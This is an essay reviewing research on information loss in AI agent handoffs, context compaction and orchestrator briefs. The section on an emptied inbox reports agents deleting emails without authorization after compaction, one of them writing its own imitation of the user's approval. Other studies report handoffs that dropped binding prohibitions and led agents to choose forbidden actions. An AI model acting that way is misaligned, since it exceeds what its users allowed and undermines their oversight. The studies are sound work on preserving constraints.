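The theoretical gap widens quickly as the manual grows. A one-way message needs on the order of 1,024 bits to answer any possible question about 1,024 entries. If the question comes first, ten bits are enough to name the entry and one to answer.

A good brief gives the subagent guidance on what to look for before the subagent decides what to leave out. The first agent's message did this, but the inspector's work sheet did not.

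Asking first used fewer than half as many tokens in messages, but about two and a half times as many in total with the larger Qwen model, because three agents had to reason instead of one. It also fails if nobody asks. Gemma, a smaller model, left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 cases and did slightly worse by asking first than with the fixed rule.

A narrow question can also leave out information the asker didn't think to request. Park and colleagues compared a coordinator that asked participants specific questions with having participants take turns addressing the whole problem. On financial tasks, taking turns scored 17.8 points higher when each participant had one key fact, and 31.4 points higher when one participant had all but one of the key facts. When the researchers replaced the coordinator's questions with a plain invitation to contribute, the coordinator's additional disadvantage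 in the second case disappeared.

Agents may also send less than they have room for. When Chu and Shen let models choose which manual entries to send, the two Qwen models sent an average of 2.8 and 4.9, though seven would have fit. In the connector task, the first speaker in a discussion had room for its three relevant facts, but its instructions advised sending at most two. With each model, the order's temperature requirement was missing from at least 40 of the 60 discussions. The agents had no reason to hide it, and the limit itself didn't force them to leave it out.

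### Complete messages that readers misuse

The holder of the manual can send all of it in a compact code. Hexadecimal packs four yes-or-no entries into one character, so a manual of 64 entries fits into 64 tokens. With this code, the larger Qwen model got every sampled case right without any question first.

With 1,024 entries, the whole manual still fitted into 256 tokens, but the same reader got only 22 of 25 cases right. When Chu and Shen reran the cases with identical messages but raised the reader's reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it got all 25 right. So errors that seem to come from a bad report may come from a reader with too little time to work through a dense one. The usual remedy of asking for shorter reports could then make the problem worse.

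Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, prove a general version of this. For any degree of compression, they can construct a task and a limited reader that always decides correctly from the raw evidence but decides wrongly almost half the time from a shorter message with all the relevant information. The proof shows only that such readers are possible. Their experiments with an actual reader, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, had mixed results. The table shows how often it chose both the right thing to work on and the right kind of action.

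| Task | No message | Short message from a larger model | Full context |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63.3% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| ToolSandbox (using software tools) | 88.9% | 65.3% | 90.3% |

On the code task, the full context cut the reader's success by more than half, while a short message helped. On the tool task, the reader already had most of the information it needed, and the larger model's message lowered its success. Messages from a second copy of the small model raised the reader's success on that task to 91.7%, so the problem was how the larger model wrote rather than messaging itself. Xie and colleagues also point out that a reader may understand a message correctly and still fail to act on it, which no improvement in the report's content would fix.

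### A better summarizer or a better reader

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accuracy depends more on the model that writes a summary or the model that reads it. A small model summarized long documents with a particular question in mind, and a larger model answered the question from the summary alone. On questions about patients' medical records, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter summarizer with a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 60%. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter reader with a 405-billion-parameter one raised it by at most 12%.

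The comparison isn't quite even, because the smallest summarizers were poor models, while a reader with 70 billion parameters was already capable. Very small readers did limit the system's performance. But once the reader was adequate, making it larger couldn't restore information missing from the summary, as one would expect from the data processing inequality.

The better summarizer's summaries were also 4.6 times shorter and contained about 5.5 times as much information per token. He and colleagues estimated the information in a summary from how much more probable the summary was given its own document than given other documents. This measures information about the document, which may not be what the reader needs, although it did correlate with accuracy in their tests.

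Lack of space doesn't seem to have caused most of the errors, since asking for three, six or nine sentences made little difference to accuracy. Of the summarizers' errors, 36% were summaries with a wrong answer, 33% had no answer, and 30% left out necessary details. A model that writes down the wrong dose has misread the record, and a longer report wouldn't correct that.

Models sometimes answer more accurately from a good summary than from the full text. On the medical records, answers based on summaries by models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were four points more accurate than GPT-4o's answers from the full records. In a research task, GPT-4o scored 2.3% higher with another model's summaries of web pages than with the pages themselves, at 28% of the cost. The experiments mostly used models that don't reason before answering, and current models read long texts better, so the advantage of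 summaries may have shrunk.

### When honest compression has to lose something

A summary is sufficient if all the records that would produce it call for the same decision. "Just under the limit" is not sufficient for a director deciding on retests, because it covers both the wells sampled in dry weather and the ones sampled after rain, which call for different decisions.

How short a summary can be and still suffice depends on the decision it has to support. If the director wants to know only whether any of the twelve wells needs a retest, a form with one tick box is enough. If she may order a retest of any combination of them, there are 2^12, or 4,096, possible lists of wells, and the form needs twelve boxes. With fewer boxes, some different lists would produce the same completed form, and she couldn't tell them apart even if the supervisor filled it in honestly. If she might ask anything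 about the wells, she needs the record itself.

An honest sender can summarize without losing anything the reader needs if the sender knows the question, the answer is short, and the form has room for it. If the sender has to write before knowing the question and doesn't have room for every possible answer, some information will be lost unless the reader can get more later. An agent that compacts its own history is often in this position because it can't know which details it will need at, say, step 200.

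Dividing the evidence creates another difficulty, even when the question is known and the summary has plenty of room. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an extreme case, equivalent to tossing three coins and asking whether the number of heads is odd. All three coins together settle the answer, but any two provide no information about it, so someone who sees only one coin can't tell from it alone that it matters.

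Something similar could happen with the Norwegian invoices. One subagent reads that the program rounds the tax on every line of an invoice, and another reads that the customers' system rounds it once, on the total. Both practices are common, so each subagent truthfully reports that it found nothing wrong in its part. The orchestrator could avoid this by asking for findings instead of verdicts, but it would then have to read many findings about code that has nothing to do with the fault.

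## Whether the loss compounds from tier to tier

Losing a tenth of a message in one handoff is a minor problem by itself, but in a hierarchy with many handoffs the damage depends on what later tiers do to the rest. Williamson assumed that each tier loses the same share of whatever reaches it, so the losses compound. He had no measurements to support this, but chains of language models now provide some.

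### Seventy agreements in Oakland

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns agreements instead of messages. In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) followed a US Economic Development Administration program in Oakland, California. *Public Policy Implementation Modeling* describes the program as an ambitious attempt in the late 1960s to reduce persistent unemployment among the city's minorities. Pressman and Wildavsky counted some 70 agreements that the program needed. If each agreement has a 99% chance of being reached, independently of the others, the chance of reaching all of them is 0.99^70, or 49%. If each has a 95% chance, the chance of reaching all of them is under 3%.

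Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the steps are not independent and that the people running a program can improve the odds. They can ask again after a refusal, put several agreements to the same people as a package, use early agreements to encourage later ones, or ask for less. If each of the 70 agreements has a 95% chance, and managers can ask a second time with the same chance, each agreement's chance rises to 99.75% and the program's rises from under 3% to 84%. If they ask only once but bundle the agreements into ten packages, each with a 95% chance, the program's chance is 60%.

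Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, reexamined the model and found no empirical basis for its probabilities. He also concluded that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out programs. The Oakland calculation therefore shows how quickly small risks can multiply, but not how often programs fail.

Bowen's objection applies to messages too, because early retellings may remove whatever is fragile and leave later ones less to remove.

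### A hundred translations

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate English texts into another language and back a hundred times, starting each round from the previous round's English. Another model then checked what share of the statements in the new text were supported by the original. This measure detects additions and alterations but not omissions, so a translation that kept only one accurate sentence would receive a perfect score.

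In the original version of one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, a bus was fined instead. After a hundred rounds, a small car had collided with a rock and received $50,000 in compensation, and there was also an explosion.

The speed of the loss depended on the language. With Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, news stories lost accuracy about four times as fast through Thai as through French. When Llama and the weaker Mistral 7B shared the work, the French results were slightly worse than either model's alone, while the Thai results fell between the two. The pair's rate of loss therefore couldn't be calculated from each model's own rate.

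The most complicated chains sent each story through four languages per round, with one of the two models chosen at random for each translation. The original story supported only 5.4% of the statements in the translated text after ten rounds, and 4% after a hundred. To fall to 5.4% in ten rounds at a constant rate, a text must keep about 75% of its accuracy each round, which would leave practically nothing after a hundred. Instead, the texts kept about 99.7% per round over the last ninety rounds. Some of the remaining 4% may have been statements too general to get wrong.

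But when the models rephrased 30 stories in English instead of translating them, accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after a hundred rounds.

### A hundred reports of the same article

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) set a task closer to reporting. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only the resulting text and the same instruction, and so on for a hundred steps. They ran this chain a hundred times and tracked 26 details.

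On average, 8.8 details survived. Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the texts settled at about nine details and 50 words. A chain that drops from 26 details to nine in 20 steps at a constant rate loses about 5% per step. If that rate had continued, an average of only one detail per eight runs would have survived.

Some details lasted much longer than others. The city's name survived in every run, and the project's cost usually did too. Half of the hedges were gone after one step, and quotations and most percentages disappeared soon after. In Bartlett's chains of people, by contrast, names and numbers were among the first details to be lost.

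Differences of this kind are enough to produce the early drop. Suppose a model always passes on nine of the 26 details and has a 29% chance of dropping each of the other 17 at every step. The text loses 19% of its details at the first step and almost none at the twentieth, when about nine are left. Each detail has a constant rate of loss, as Williamson assumed, but the rate for the whole message falls as the details that can be dropped run out.

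In most hierarchies, a message passes through only a few people, so it never reaches the stage where the loss levels off. In this example, 58% of the details are left after three steps, whereas a steady loss of 5% per step would leave 85%. An estimate of the loss per tier based on a long chain's average would therefore be far too low for a short chain.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested what people learned from the final texts. On four factual questions, participants who read the original article averaged 81% correct, compared with 42% for those who read a version that had been through the chain. Almost no one in the second group knew how many jobs the project would create or which councilman had opposed it. They did rate their version as less informative, so they had some sense that things were missing.

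In a separate experiment, ten texts about artificial sweeteners contained the same facts but ranged from very cautious to absurdly certain. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, they started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after a hundred retellings they had all moved to about 4.4. The cautious texts became more certain, as March and Simon's concept of uncertainty absorption would predict, but the overconfident ones became milder. A reader at the end of such a chain therefore can't infer from the tone how sure the first sender was. Readers also found the retold versions of both a cautious and an assertive text more credible than the originals.

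All of this comes from one model, and the instruction to share the important parts invited it to leave things out.

### How much the instructions matter

Several experiments changed the instructions and kept the rest of the chain the same. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reran an earlier experiment in which fifteen agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from the original significantly faster. Mohamed and colleagues found that their models preserved more when the prompt forbade them to add, omit or modify any detail.

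They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. With the temperature close to zero, the accuracy of stories translated through French fell a little in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same. A translator that always makes the same choices can reach a text that it reproduces every time, after which extra rounds cause no further loss.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, compared three instructions in chains of 50 steps. The models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers measured each text's tone, length and difficulty instead of its facts, and they used models that are now old. For each property, they fitted a straight line:

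final value = I + s × initial value.

Texts that start out different stay different if s is close to 1 and end up much the same if s is close to 0. Repeatedly feeding the final value back into the formula leads to I/(1 − s), which the researchers call an *attractor*. The attractor was stronger when the instruction gave more freedom, so it was strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase".

The result of a single step poorly predicted the results later in the chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

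Changing the instructions partway can also distort a message more than many steps under the old ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara had Gemini pass on an anxious social media post about a new job. After a hundred steps between agents, 96% of the texts still read mainly as anxious. They then asked for one more version, written for a human reader, and the share fell to 27%. Most of the others had become hopeful.

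In an office, each tier writes for a different reader, so the rate of loss probably changes at every step. The supervisor in the environmental agency wrote for a busy division head, and the division head wrote for a director who was about to call a mayor.

### Eight agents in the same unfamiliar world

In these experiments, the first sender already had everything worth passing on. But people often have to delegate work before anybody understands it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied this case using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules.

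One world shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, two of which indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one more move in between. The agent isn't told the goal and has to work all this out by trying things. Its "life" ends when it runs out of moves, breaks a rule that stops everything, or reaches the goal. Its score is the number of marks it has earned, from 0 to 5. The next life has the same rules but a different starting position, so remembering the exact moves doesn't help.

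Each world comes with a note by its designer that explains the rules in at most 300 characters. The weakest model tested reached the goal in 96% of its lives with this note and in fewer than 1% without it. So for every world, there is a summary that fits the space available and contains what the next agent needs.

Liu compared two ways of learning over eight lives. In one, a single agent plays all eight and keeps its whole history. In the other, eight agents form a chain and play one life each, and all a new agent knows about the earlier lives is a note of up to 300 characters from the agent before it. Both go through the same starting positions in the same order. The table gives average scores, and those for the chain and the single agent cover only lives five to eight.

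| Model | No information | Chain of notes | One agent with its history | Designer's note | Share of learning lost in the chain |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
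| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

The last column shows the chain's shortfall divided by the single agent's gain over an agent with no information. Every model learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life. For the other two, it did about as well as the single agent did in its third life or earlier. But the chains were still improving at the end, so the notes were passing on some of what earlier agents had learned.

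### Where the loss came from

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. A new agent takes over each time, the past has to fit into 300 characters, and the writer of each note has seen only the previous note and one life. To separate the effects of these differences, Liu ran two more chains. In one, each new agent receives the complete record of all earlier lives and no note. In the other, each new agent still receives a 300-character note, but the writer of the note can consult the complete record.

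Let M be the single agent's score, F the score with the full record, C the score with notes written from the record, and R the score with ordinary notes. Then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

The terms on the right are the losses from changing the agent, compressing once, and compressing repeatedly. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, R was 1.65, C was 3.47, F was 4.29 and M was 4.24. The next table gives these losses in marks for three models, each on its own ten worst worlds.

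| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Replacing the agent caused no clear harm. A new agent given the full record did about as well as the one that had been there throughout, and with GPT-6 Astra, new agents did slightly better.

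Writing the notes from the record recovered 70% of the total loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which was worse at summarizing a full record. The 82% slightly overstates the recovery, because GPT-6 Astra's newcomers outperformed the single agent, which made the total loss smaller. Measured against a newcomer who has the full record, the shares are 69% for Sol, 60% for Astra and 47% for Terra.

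Choosing the ten worlds with the largest losses may also exaggerate the effect, because some of those losses will just be bad luck. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%, and the notes did not get longer.

Longer notes also helped. When Liu allowed 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol's score with ordinary notes rose from 1.65 to 3.83, but allowing 3,000 brought no further gain. Liu attributes the improvement to the room a longer note has for observations that the writer can't yet interpret. A writer with the record doesn't need the extra room, and its score stayed at 3.47 when the limit rose to 1,500.

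Changing the instructions made little difference. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one raised its score only from 1.65 to 1.98. It scored 1.57 when asked for a ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open. With 1,500 characters, it scored 3.49 when asked to mark which rules it had verified and record what it couldn't explain, compared with 3.83 for the plain request.

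This differs from the retelling chains, where instructions had a clear effect. An instruction to be accurate helps a writer who has the information, but Liu's writers often didn't have it, because many of the rules become visible only when an agent compares several lives. Like someone who sees only one of the three coins in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's example, a writer with one life can't tell which observation will matter once the others are known. It leaves that observation out, so the next agent has nothing to compare.

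The pattern across worlds supports this explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds where the single agent reached the goal within two lives, 0.62 in the 20 worlds where the agent needed three or four, and 1.01 in the 23 where it needed more or never reached the goal. Weaker models lost most in worlds that were easy for the strongest models. As models improve, the loss may therefore move to harder tasks instead of disappearing.

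### Why the notes level off

Because each world's rules form a list of facts, Liu could also check every note fact by fact. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes had 30% of the facts right after the first life and 50% after the fifth, with no improvement after that. A fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time.

These two rates are enough for a simple illustration, which is not a calculation of Liu's. Let f be the share of facts that are right in one note, and treat all the others as missing. The share in the next note is

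0.89f + 0.14(1 − f) = 0.14 + 0.75f.

The share stops changing when f equals 0.14 + 0.75f, which happens at 0.14/0.25, or 56%. If the writers see no life of their own and have only the previous note, they can't supply missing facts, so each note has 0.89 times as many correct facts as the one before.

| Note | With fresh evidence at each step | With no fresh evidence |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
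| 3 | 41% | 24% |
| 5 | 48% | 19% |
| 8 | 53% | 13% |
| 20 | 56% | 3% |

The middle column is close to what Liu found, although the real notes levelled off slightly earlier and lower. The right-hand column is Williamson's model with a = 0.89. The loss stops growing if the writers can find things out for themselves, even at a modest rate.

If each step keeps a share r of the correct facts and supplies a share g of the missing ones, the share of facts the notes have right levels off at g/(g + 1 − r), so g matters as much as r. In a set of worlds that included the hardest ones, GPT-6.1 Sol supplied 8% of the missing facts at each step with ordinary notes and 16% when it could read the record. With r at 0.89, the formula gives 42% and 59%. The actual late notes had fewer facts right, 24% and 47%, but the gap between the two conditions was similar.

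The illustration treats every fact alike, and the library article shows how misleading that can be. The 89% also comes from agents that could see some of their facts confirmed while they played. An agent that had only a note might drop more facts, or it might drop fewer because it would see nothing to make it doubt them.

### Finding things out again

A study of success rates can miss the work it takes to recover lost information. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 software repairs and had another agent take over. The second agent always received the program's partly changed files. In some runs it also received the first agent's full log, and in others it received notes.

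Successors typically took 57% to 59% fewer steps with the log than with the files alone, and 20% to 46% fewer with notes. Success rates changed less. When Qwen took over from another copy of itself, it completed 46% of the repairs with the files alone, 51% with either of two kinds of notes, and 53% with the log. Devstral, a weaker successor, gained more, from 34% with the files alone to about 44% with notes and 49% with the log.

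So when a handoff leaves something out, the next agent can often recover it from the files, but doing so takes time. This is hardest for things that leave no trace in the files. If the first agent had changed the program in response to a failed test, its successor could see the change but not the failure. When interrupted at such points, Qwen typically needed 122 steps with the files alone, compared with 99 across all interruptions.

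The experiment covers only one handoff per repair, so it can't show whether the extra work builds up over several. It does show that passing on more text can save reading later. With the log, the successor's first prompt was 87,000 characters, about nine times as long as with notes, but successors with the log still read far less in total than successors with only the files.

### Successors and superiors

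Liu's agents do the same job one after another, like inspectors who each spend a year in the district and leave a note for the next. Because they are not ranked one above another, as the supervisor, the division head and the director are, the experiment provides only limited evidence about tiers.

Each of Liu's agents plays in the world, so it can notice what the previous note left out. A division head who never visits a well is much less likely to notice such gaps, and is closer to the right-hand column of the last table. But a division head can compare reports from several districts, which no agent in Liu's chain could do. A superior also often needs less detail than a successor. The director doesn't have to know how to take a sample, so she doesn't need some of the detail that disappears on the way up to her.

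The numbers don't transfer directly either, because Liu doesn't claim the loss would be as large in real work, and a report in the agency passes through two intermediaries, not six. The result applies most directly to an agent that repeatedly compacts its history and writes each summary from the last one. Liu recommends keeping the record outside the agent's context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary.

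The agency could do the same. The division head could write to the director from the inspector's field notes instead of the supervisor's one sentence, and would then see the details about the rain and well number 11. But the division head would also have to read the field notes for the other dozen matters, and the agency has a supervisor partly so that nobody higher up has to read them.

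## Which instructions fade on the way down

The environmental agency director's three instructions about the wells reached different levels. The request to test the wells reached the inspector, the priority for families with small children reached only the supervisor, and the ban on last year's laboratory reached only the division head. Fidelity averages over these differences, so an order can score quite well even after losing its only prohibition.

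### Results and methods in 215 departments

In 1978 the management researcher William Ouchi compared two ways managers control the people below them. *Output control* means judging people by their results, such as the number of wells they sampled. *Behaviour control* means watching how they work and correcting them. His data came from 2,363 questionnaires and covered 215 departments.

Output control passed through three levels of the hierarchy with relatively little loss, but behaviour control showed almost no consistency between levels. How closely a manager supervised her subordinates barely predicted how closely they supervised their own.

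Ouchi's analysis suggested that behaviour control depends on local conditions, so it is unlikely to pass down a hierarchy intact. For example, a supervisor goes out to the wells with three new inspectors but stays in the office if all three are experienced, whatever the division head does.

Some of what looks like loss here may therefore be good management. Ouchi measured whether neighbouring levels relied on the same kind of control, and didn't follow particular orders down the hierarchy. Still, local conditions would make orders about method harder to pass on. "Fourteen wells by 20 June" means the same to everybody and a supervisor can check it by counting, but people at every tier have to interpret "Be tactful with the residents" for themselves, often without knowing why the director asked for it.

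### What agents leave out when they brief themselves

When an agent compacts its history, it writes a summary that serves as its own briefing. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions that included compaction in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They used language models to extract 269 instructions that users had given before compaction and to judge whether the next summary still contained each one. The examples in the table are invented.

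| Kind of instruction | Example | Missing from the summary |
| :- | :- | :- |
| What to build | Add a button that exports the invoice | 6.2% |
| How to work | Run the tests after every change | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | Leave the vendor directory alone | 36.8% |

Across all seven kinds of instruction, 19% were missing. With a second judge from another model family, the figure was 24.5%, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between instructions about what to build and the other two kinds is nearly sixfold.

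Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover its goals from the work itself. An agent that has forgotten a request for an export button can reread the files, find the half-built button, and see what the user wanted. But a directory the agent was told to stay out of looks like any other directory, so if the summary omits that instruction, the agent can't recover it from anything on the disk.

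This explains why a lost prohibition does more harm than a lost goal, but not why agents omit prohibitions more often, since they write the summary before they reread anything. To explain the omissions, Salle and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the prohibitions only to continue correctly.

They also ran a benchmark in which agents had to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Three rules forbade copying the program, using the internet, and submitting anything other than an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from an agent's first summary and about two from its tenth, although agents were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. Part of the increase may come from the mix of models, since the GPT models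 compacted often and probably wrote most of the later summaries.

GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compacting earlier did not measurably change how well the finished programs worked, so a developer who watched only the test scores could not have told that the summaries had left out rules.

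Prohibitions can weaken even when nobody summarizes anything. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over a long conversation, agents keep following requirements but increasingly violate prohibitions. One possible reason is that each time an agent follows a requirement, its output becomes an example for the next turn, whereas obeying a prohibition produces no such example. The paper's preferred explanation is that by turn 25, a prohibition given at turn 2 has to compete with 23 turns of later text. Its experiment couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

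### An inbox that an agent emptied without permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described how an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. According to press reports, the deletions began after the size of the inbox triggered compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tried to reproduce this. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest which of 460 emails in a mailbox to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Compaction happened at 100,000 tokens, before the agent could have read the whole inbox. They then used a script to tell it to carry on, without ever authorizing a deletion. They ran 100 sessions, continuing from each of 20 different summaries with five wordings of "carry on".

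| Stage | Sessions in which the agent deleted emails |
| :- | :- |
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated in the next message | 13 of 100 |

Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary omitted the instruction, and in two of the other 25 (8%), where the summary kept it.

The before-and-after comparison isn't entirely fair, because an agent that has nearly finished reading an inbox may be more inclined to start deleting. Repeating the instruction is a cleaner test, since those sessions started from the same summaries and mailbox. It prevented more than half of the violations. In one that remained, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

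Wang and colleagues then placed 15 instructions of various kinds in long conversations and records of agents' work. Some restricted actions, such as opening a confidential folder. Others were harmless preferences, such as using metric units. On average, the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions, but GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. Instructions about how to reach an answer were generally kept least often, which is consistent with the coding sessions, but no kind of instruction averaged above 36%.

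Instructions were much more likely to survive summarization when they came late in the history or the history was short. When gpt-oss-120b summarized records of tool use with one prompt, it kept 36% of the instructions in the first message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message before compaction. In histories of 10,000 tokens, it kept about 90%. Summaries were nearly as long for short histories as for long ones, so the summary of a 100,000-token history had to cover ten times as much text in roughly the same space.

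Keeping instructions in a separate list solved most of the problem. A small model read each user message as it arrived and copied any lasting instruction into the list, which the system attached unchanged to every later summary. With this list, 90% to 95% of the instructions survived. When agents had to choose between an action that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it, they chose correctly at least 93% of the time with the list and about 54% of the time with the summary alone, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

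Asking the summarizing model to look out for such instructions helped much less, and the model still kept fewer than 40% of them in ordinary chats. The list works on the same principle as Downs's messages that nobody along the way can reword. Copying an instruction when the user gives it also means the copyist reads one message instead of several hundred.

### How far this carries to briefs for others

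Neither of these studies tested delegation, and Salle and colleagues leave subagents to future work. An orchestrator writing a brief is in an easier position than an agent compacting its history. The orchestrator doesn't have to condense everything it has read. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the histories. The orchestrator also keeps the user's instructions after writing the brief, so it can still object if a subagent reports a change to the vendor directory. Some omissions are also correct, because a subagent that only searches files doesn't need a rule about sending emails.

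We can therefore learn little about delegation from the percentages, but the hypothesis about why agents omit prohibitions applies to it better. Someone writing a brief thinks about what the reader needs to get started, and the reader can start without knowing the prohibitions.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested handoffs between agents. In their tasks, one agent reviews a request and correctly finds an obstacle, such as a security approval needed before anyone may send a document. A model then writes a handoff, and another agent acts on it without seeing the underlying policy. The obstacle never lost its force when the handoff stated it in full. Light summarizing weakened it in 25% of cases, though the final agent took no forbidden actions. In what the researchers call a normal handoff, the obstacle lost its force every time, and the final agent chose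 a forbidden action in 54% of cases.

Handoffs often still mentioned the approval, but only as a remark. In one example, the handoff called it a formality that somebody could complete later. A reader who checked only whether the handoff mentioned the approval would have found nothing missing.

Sun and colleagues then repaired damaged handoffs one piece at a time. Without any repair, the final agent chose a forbidden action in 81% of cases. Adding the name of the missing approval reduced this only to 73%, but adding a label marking the matter as blocking the action reduced it to zero. So the final agent mainly needed to know that the rule was binding, and knowing only its subject helped little.

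That label had more effect in the experiment than it would in most offices, because the final agent was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative and to go ahead if it contained only caveats. The tasks were also artificial, and some handoffs were designed to include pressure to continue.

### A field name that the subagent never received

In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues had models build AI agents for simulated businesses. In the researchers' own setup, an orchestrator interviews the customer and delegates the programming to a subagent, which sees only what the orchestrator writes to it. The orchestrator's standing instructions specified that documents would arrive in a field called `file_data`. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator left that name out of every brief, and the finished program couldn't read the documents.

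The loss could occur only in the 126 builds that involved attached documents, and it occurred in 29 of them (23%). Of those 29 losses, 24 came from a single task, reviewing contracts for policy breaches, whose specification had no section on the interface. In one of these builds, the orchestrator wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed three field names, all wrong, so the program never read the contract.

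On that task, builds that lost the name averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others. Weaker models account for more of the losses and would probably have scored lower anyway, so the missing name doesn't explain the whole difference. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in 18 builds each. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in four, and GPT-OSS-120B in eight.

Three of these models also worked in their makers' own coding tools, where the agent that reads the specification also writes the code. The agent read the attachments in all 54 of those builds.

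Ten percent is a low estimate of how often orchestrators fail to pass something on. Srivastava and colleagues searched for exact field names because a program either contains them or doesn't. They had no comparable way to count missing business rules or answers from the customer.

The field name also complicates the contrast between results and methods. It is part of the description of what to build, the kind of instruction that survived best in the coding sessions. But like a prohibition, it was something the subagent could not find anywhere else. The orchestrator's guidance was to "include relevant context", and a paraphrase that any human colleague would accept can still break a program.

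Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the interface specification as a file, so the orchestrator doesn't have to restate it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a working system whose orchestrator can attach other material, such as a style guide, an earlier agent's notes, or a list of statements known to be false, each with a counterexample. This works for anything already written down, though each attachment gives the subagent more to read.

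### Details that the user never gave

An orchestrator can pass on everything it received and still send a subagent to look for the wrong thing. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for simple facts, such as the years in which five books came out. Some facts were older than the models' knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends. The models had to find newer facts on the web. In the delegated arrangements, only the subagents could search. The table shows average accuracy.

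| Arrangement | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No web search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Delegation made little difference for older facts. For newer ones, it lowered performance by about ten percentage points, although the subagents had the same search tools as the single agent.

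One reason is that orchestrators added details to their briefs. One list of titles included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The novel was not in GPT-5's training data, and GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met". The subagent correctly answered 2015. In another case, GPT-5's brief described Kathryn Stockett's new novel *The Calamity Club* as a film. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave the user that year.

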